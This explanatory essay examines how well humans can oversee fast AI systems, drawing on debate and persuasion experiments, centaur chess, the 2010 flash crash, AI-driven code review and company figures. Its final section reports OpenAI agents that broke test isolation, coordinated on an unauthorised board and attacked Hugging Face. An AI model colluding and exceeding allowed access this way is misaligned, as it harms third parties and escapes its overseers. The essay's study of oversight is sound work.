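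A team can achieve synergy without the person evaluating any of the AI's answers, if she answers the questions she is certain about and accepts the AI's answers to the rest. Suppose she knows a fifth of the answers for certain and the AI is right about 75% of every kind of question. The team scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%, five points above the AI alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the team scores 96%, only one point above the AI.

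### Judges who hear AI debaters

Another way to help an overseer is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and the overseer picks the winner. The proposal relies on truthful arguments having an advantage, for example because an opponent can expose a lie that the overseer would have missed.

Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 in one format or the other. Those who held mainstream views beforehand switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions. Consultancy also made people more confident when they stayed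 wrong.

Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a larger experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three short turns each. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

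When several judges voted, with different weights, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers also asked some people about a related claim that the debaters had not discussed, and accuracy on that claim rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a transfer of the benefit, but its own statistical test gives no evidence that the change was more than chance.

Debate thus helped people who started out misinformed, but their accuracy of 57.6% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also tried two AI models as judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were correct about 85% of the time before hearing any debate. A person with two expert debaters therefore did much worse than a weaker AI with none, so the team fell short of the standard set by its better member. Replacing the person with that AI isn't a simple solution either, because debate had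 mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Earlier results were just as uneven. Carro and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge and so had facts to reveal. Without such an advantage, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, which neither helped raters when the AI was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. They think raters may have ignored the debate because it gave them twice as much text as any other kind of help.

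The comparison with consultancy, in which the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, also makes debate look better than it may be in use. Real assistants are wrong less often, and when one is right in 95% of cases, it is hard to do better than always following it. But that strategy fails in the other 5%, which are the cases an overseer is meant to catch.

### A wide channel carries influence too

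The machines in all these experiments were meant to inform the overseers, or at least to win an argument under fixed rules. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a machine's only task is to change someone's mind. The researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

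In the first experiment, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

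The second experiment bears on the channel between person and machine. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its four-point advantage over expert debaters who had since trained against it, and was about as persuasive as they were. The advantage had come from sending more text, faster, but because the experiment restricted length and speed together, it can't show which mattered more.

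The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims was closely correlated with how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had actually made up.

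The AI also influenced behaviour. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a professional fundraiser who had worked for the charity's former fundraising firm. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about elections but less so about oversight, because a supervisor who is persuaded only briefly can still approve a dangerous command.

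The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers discussing politics, with no duty to check anything, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. The results therefore don't show that an AI can talk a trained reviewer into approving bad code. They do count against assuming that a wider channel from machine to person always gives the person more control. Musk wanted such a channel to be vastly faster than text, and the AI needed only more text at a higher speed to beat world champions.

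They also complicate the advice to show overseers evidence instead of verdicts, because streams of apparent evidence persuaded people here. The difference may be that Jain and colleagues' assistant could not invent quotations, because software guaranteed that each one came from the web page it cited, although the page itself might be unreliable or irrelevant. Giving an overseer more of an AI's evidence probably helps only if something other than the AI checks that evidence.

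### The price of a correction

Most of these experiments measured accuracy but not time. The fact-checking study gives enough detail to estimate the time roughly. People with evidence gave about 15 ratings an hour, and each sentence received about six, so the 280 hard sentences took more than 100 hours of human work. The system got nearly 70 more sentences right than the AI alone, so each additional correct answer took over an hour and a half of human work.

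That would be well worth it if one of the sentences concerned the dose of a drug, but not for most of what a chatbot writes. A competing system without human raters would have finished much sooner, with 87.7% accuracy instead of 91.3%. None of these experiments included such a competitor. METR measured time, but only compared people using AI with people working without it. None of the experiments compared the team with a better AI that could have been bought with the money spent on the raters' wages.

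The tasks were also short. A rating took about four minutes, a persuasive conversation 14 minutes, and a programming task two hours. Someone who supervises an agent for months could learn its habits and typical mistakes, as the fact-checkers partly did, or stop paying attention, as Anthropic's testers did within one session.

Another problem is that developers release new models faster than researchers can publish. The first METR trial used models from early 2025, and Recchia and colleagues used one from 2023. A stronger model raises the score that the team has to beat, but it may also be a better assistant, so researchers can't simply adjust an old result up or down. Jain and colleagues add that such studies will become harder to run. To score a team against an AI, researchers need the right answers, which they get from human experts. Once the AI is as good as the experts, nobody can easily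 tell whether a person who overruled it was right.

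## Observations from chess, markets and AI agents at work

Chess players pitted teams of people and computers against computers alone long before researchers ran similar experiments with language models. They continued for years, with prize money at stake, while the computers improved. Financial markets and software companies also have long experience with machines that work much faster than people. This evidence doesn't come from controlled experiments, but it shows how people behave over months of work.

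### From Advanced Chess to freestyle

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled his next idea, a partnership between people and machines that would produce "the highest level of chess ever played". He tried it in León, Spain, in 1998, in a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a computer, a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. According to *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*, an anonymous web page, the match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had previously beaten Topalov 4–0. The computers had cancelled out his advantage in tactics. No computer played without a human partner, so the match couldn't show whether a partnership was stronger than a computer alone.

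In 2005 the chess software company ChessBase hosted a "freestyle" tournament on its server, where entrants could use any help they liked. Hydra, a chess computer with special hardware, entered in versions with 16 and 32 processors. Both were eliminated before the quarter-finals, which ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) called the shock of the event. One computer playing without human help did reach the quarter-finals, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine then "completely outclassed" it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

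The winners were a bigger surprise. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified them as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with ratings of 1685 and 1398. Some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher. In the Elo system that chess uses, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to win this share of the points:

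1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a chess player rated 1,000 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 0.3%. A team of amateurs using three ordinary computers and four chess engines (programs that choose moves) won a tournament final 2.5–1.5 against a team that included a grandmaster, a second strong player and computers of their own.

Kasparov put the result down to the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process, in a passage reproduced by Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*. Much of that process may have been choosing between engines. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says that the person in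 such a team usually added no chess judgement of his own and mainly decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed.

Kasparov's formula is based on very few games. The amateurs won the four-game final by a single point. A team called ZackS entered again two years later and finished 54th out of 112. The 2005 results better support the broader finding that the strongest teams beat the strongest computers playing alone.

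### How the teams lost their lead

Hybrid teams' lead over engines alone was already shrinking in 2006. A team running Hydra won the second freestyle tournament (ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*), and four engines without human partners reached the final. The organisers had sped up the games for that event, but for the third they slowed them down again, to an hour per player plus 15 seconds a move, to give people more time to contribute.

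Human help didn't improve results for long. Nickel (2007) reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that an engine playing alone won the main stage of the sixth event, which used the same hour-long format, with 6.5 points out of 8. No grandmaster qualified for the final. Five of the ten qualifiers were engines playing alone. About half of all entrants had let their engines play automatically, so this share is roughly what one would expect if the people made no difference.

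The winning engine may have won because its owner had a better computer. It ran on 32 processors, while the other strong entrants mostly had four or eight. Nickel also noted that no engine playing alone had yet won a freestyle final. Many players wanted even longer games, which they thought would give people a better chance. The series ended in 2008 after eight tournaments, according to the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*.

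### Do people still add anything?

If people can still improve on what chess engines do alone, they should be most likely to do so in correspondence chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines, and they have about 50 days for every ten moves.

The human contribution to correspondence chess survived for at least a decade after the engines had caught up in freestyle. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes wins that he owed to his own research. In one game he reached a position from a 2014 book, and the engines of the time recommended castling. That would have kept White a pawn ahead, but Black could have held the endgame. Edwards instead moved a rook and reached a winning endgame that was too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth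 move that he called "human inspired and computer confirmed".

Then engines based on neural networks arrived. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, compared with twelve more for the winner of the fifth, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game from the final, Edwards had a four-step plan to lure one of his opponent's pawns down the board. It took him 37 moves to get the pawn to b5. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which makes the game a draw under the rules. He tried something else, but the game still ended in a draw. He thinks such slow manoeuvres may be the main hope left for human players.

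The latest final, that of the 34th championship, supports his pessimism. By August 2026, 20 months after it began, 54% of its games had ended, all in draws, according to the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* by Tani (2026). That is about 73 draws if this final has 17 players, the number the ICCF hopes for in the next one.

The draws have two possible explanations. The players may be copying their engines' moves and contributing nothing. Or chess may be a draw with good play, and a player who improves slightly on her engine's moves may still draw because her opponent's engine is strong enough to hold the position. Some players insist that a person is still essential in the opening, where the number of possibilities is greatest, and the draws don't disprove this.

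A fair test would start from unbalanced positions, where a mistake can lose the game, and match correspondence players against engines running alone on the same hardware for the same number of days. The ICCF has taken the first of these steps in a trial, but both sides are still people with engines. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum thread started by Uski, a member describes the trial, which requires strong players to begin from prescribed openings.

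On the present evidence, people added a lot to chess engines' play in 2005, less in 2017, and too little to affect results at the top today. They may still add something, but that hardly matters to a rival deciding whether to pay for a human player. There is also no sign in the record that people make a team worse, at least when they have days to think, since the finalists are not losing games by overruling their engines.

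The pace of play seems to have mattered as much as the strength of the engines. People lost their edge around 2007 in games where each player had an hour, but kept it for roughly another ten years in games that allowed days for each move. Marginal Revolution reports that a program now chooses which engine to follow, which used to be the person's job.

People are still interested, however, and Tani reports that entries for the preliminary rounds of the world championship rose by almost 23% in a year. Chess players can enjoy a game even when they barely influence the result, but enjoyment isn't a reason for a company to employ a supervisor.

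### A crash faster than people could follow

In markets, the same problem was more dangerous because people couldn't take days over each move. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explained it that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

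They traced the crash to one investor that sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. A trader could have managed the sale personally, but according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

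That instruction keeps the seller to a small share of the market, but it also makes the algorithm sell faster when panic raises trading volume. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If prices then start to fall and alarmed traders exchange 60,000 in a minute, it sells 5,400. A person handling the order would probably have noticed the falling price and waited.

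FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Longer-term investors sold about 80,000 in all and bought only about 50,000, so short-term traders had to absorb the rest. Orders to buy a large fund that tracks the same index fell to a quarter of their morning level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, which gave buyers a chance to return. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and began to recover. The algorithm still had its faulty instruction and kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. If it completed the order, more than half of its sales came after the pause and did no obvious harm.

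Nobody could have worked out what was wrong in five seconds. Zheng and Meister's estimate for conscious tasks implies that a person processes about 50 bits in that time, enough to cancel an order but not to investigate a market. The official explanation, reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), is that a pause lets traders reassess their strategies and lets algorithms "reset their parameters". This pause was so short that the algorithms must have done much of the adjusting. The blogger Kevin Drum found this "kinda scary" because events were no longer happening at human speeds (Drum, 2010).

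### Limits set in advance

The regulators' first response gave people more time. In June 2010 the SEC approved "circuit breakers" for individual shares, beginning with those in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it had to stop for five minutes, 60 times as long as the pause in May. That is long enough for a trader to read the news, call a colleague and switch off a faulty program.

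With a circuit breaker, people decide before the emergency how large and how fast a price move must be to halt trading, and how long the halt should last. After that, nobody has to watch. This avoids the problem Singer described with the C-RAM gun, whose operator has half a second to overrule it. It also avoids the approval fatigue of Anthropic's testers, because the rule works equally well however long it has been in use.

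CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the halt applied to every American exchange at once. If only one exchange had stopped, traders could have moved their orders to another, and the exchange that stopped would have lost business without calming the market. A company that halts its AI agents while its rivals' agents keep working is in the same position.

Automatic halts are easier to design for markets than they would be for AI agents, because danger in a market shows up in the price, a single number that everyone can see, and stopping for five minutes is usually safe. A coding agent that sends customers' passwords to a stranger may not produce any unusual number. Companies can still set limits on what they can track, such as how much money an agent spends, how many files it deletes or which outside computers it contacts. But these limits would catch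 only the kinds of harm that someone had anticipated, and stopping an agent halfway through changing a database may leave the database in a worse state than letting the agent finish.

### A company that doubled its output

Software companies have mostly dealt with the speed of agents by having people check less. The most detailed record is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests (bundles of code changes) they completed within a year.

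The developers roughly met the target of doubling output in the tenth month. Little changed when the target was announced. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI tools, then kept growing as she used them more. Part of the doubling came from a general trend at the company. The researchers' main estimate of the gain from AI is 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026, but other methods gave smaller average effects, the lowest about 14%. They also checked whether developers were gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical pull request had become larger.

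| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one other person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310. By the percentages in the table, reviewers commented on 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310, so they were doing more careful reviewing in total. But the number of pull requests that went through without any human review rose from 11 to about 99.

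Individual reviewers seem to have reached a limit. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She may have read those carefully, but the approvals alone can't show whether she did. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is ambiguous in the same way.

The measures showed no sudden drop in code quality. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have replaced the people adequately, many of the human reviews may never have caught much, or the damage may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service breakdowns and code that will be hard to maintain.

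The company also chose conditions that favoured AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. In its older code, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and could have been due to chance. Companies with old programs and tight budgets may speed up much less, which would put less pressure on their reviewers.

### Review in open projects

Open-source projects show a weaker form of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) with no trace of AI, a share that held steady from early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by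 contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it.

For contributors described as "fleet operators", who apparently run many agents at once, the proportion of work reviewed by other people fell below 30%. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents existed, so this group was never typical. Still, the people who produce the most with AI have their work checked least, and their share of all code is likely to grow.

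*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source work written by people and AI together got no explicit review. Projects usually take longer over changes from outsiders than over those from code owners, but with AI involved they accepted outsiders' changes faster and with less scrutiny. Outsiders, who submitted two-thirds of the changes, may have been sending in simpler ones, which would explain some of the speed.

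Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). By Amdahl's law, AI would produce a gap that size if it left about 64% of the work as slow as before. That share could include review, testing and decisions about what to release. But much of the extra code may also not have been worth releasing, in which case faster reviewers wouldn't close the gap.

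### Half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026 one engineer, Jarred Sumner, supervised copies of Claude as they translated more code than any person could have read. They moved Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies worked at once and translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days.

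That is about 49,000 lines a day. If a line of code contains eight words or symbols, reading one day's lines at the speed of ordinary prose would take 28 hours. Sumner says he read "a lot of the code", comparing the old and new versions side by side. Reading both versions at that speed for eight hours a day, he could have covered about 14% of the code. The agents also wrote far more than the final program, producing 690 million tokens before the merge, or about 730 a second around the clock. Keeping up with that would have taken more than 140 people reading day and night.

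Sumner concentrated on the instructions instead. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and read through the resulting guide. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began overwriting one another's work, so he changed their instructions and started again. Later he noticed that they were writing long comments justifying clumsy workarounds. He added one sentence telling the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed such a comment, and within hours the 64 agents had stopped writing them.

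At least two other agents reviewed the code each agent wrote. They saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice. The reviewers were also copies of Claude, so they may have shared some of the writer's blind spots.

The strongest check came from Bun's existing tests, which people had built up over years. On one system Sumner lists, they include 60,624 tests that make almost 1.4 million checks. They are written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on the new version. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests had run and that nobody had deleted any.

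Nineteen known faults still got through, and the team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, one kind of internal check always runs, but Rust removes the equivalent check from finished releases. Removing one such check also removed an instruction the program needed, so the fault didn't appear in the test version. A tired human reader could easily have missed this too, because the two lines look almost identical. Another fault should have been easier to spot, because an agent had filled in a temporary value and marked it as temporary in a comment. Nobody replaced it, so large projects hit a limit that was about 30 times too low.

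Sumner works for Anthropic and was using one of its unreleased models, so he had reasons to present the project as a success. But others can check parts of his account. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which is evidence that Anthropic had put the new version into a product that runs on millions of devices. The company waited about a month after the merge before doing so.

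The project suited this approach unusually well because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and the tests checked whether it did. The programmer who wants a new password page has no old program or tests to work from. She would have to write the tests herself, or have an agent write them and then check them. Sumner could stay in control of 11 days' work largely because he and his colleagues had spent about five years writing code and tests that specified what they wanted from Bun.

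### What AI companies report about their own agents

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on how much their agents do alone, but they compiled the figures themselves and benefit from appearing to be ahead.

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, so they have moved from being in the loop to being on it. Anthropic used its own models to judge which work qualified. Even if the models counted too much work as led by Claude, the rise over six months is large, unless the way they judged also changed.

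OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Someone had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The figure excludes failed tasks and doesn't distinguish a one-word answer from an hour of repairs.

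It does suggest that people still contribute something to long tasks, at least for now. It also shows how quickly interruptions add up. Suppose a supervisor runs 64 agents, as Sumner did, on tasks of six hours each, and half of the tasks need her help once. She gets a request about every 11 minutes, each about work she hasn't been following. With ten agents, she would get one every 72 minutes, which leaves time to find out what each agent has been doing.

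Both figures measure how often people are involved but give little evidence of whether their involvement is effective. The best company data on effectiveness remain Anthropic's tests of its approval prompts, in which most people let a dangerous command through.

### Seven hundred agents and nine days

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates the scale at which agents can act before anyone understands what they are doing. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack.

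The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's account, also from August, the company worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably done it, and then moved to contain them.

No supervisor could have kept up by reading. If each of the 70,000 items contained 100 words, one person would need about 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, to read them all. Investigators could take that time afterwards and had AI to help them search, but someone trying to stop the attack would have had three days at most.

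Regulators also took a long time, almost five months, to publish their findings on the flash crash. But the exchange's safeguard did not depend on knowing the cause, and it had stopped trading within minutes of the sharpest fall. No equivalent safeguard stopped OpenAI's agents when they first reached a computer outside the test.
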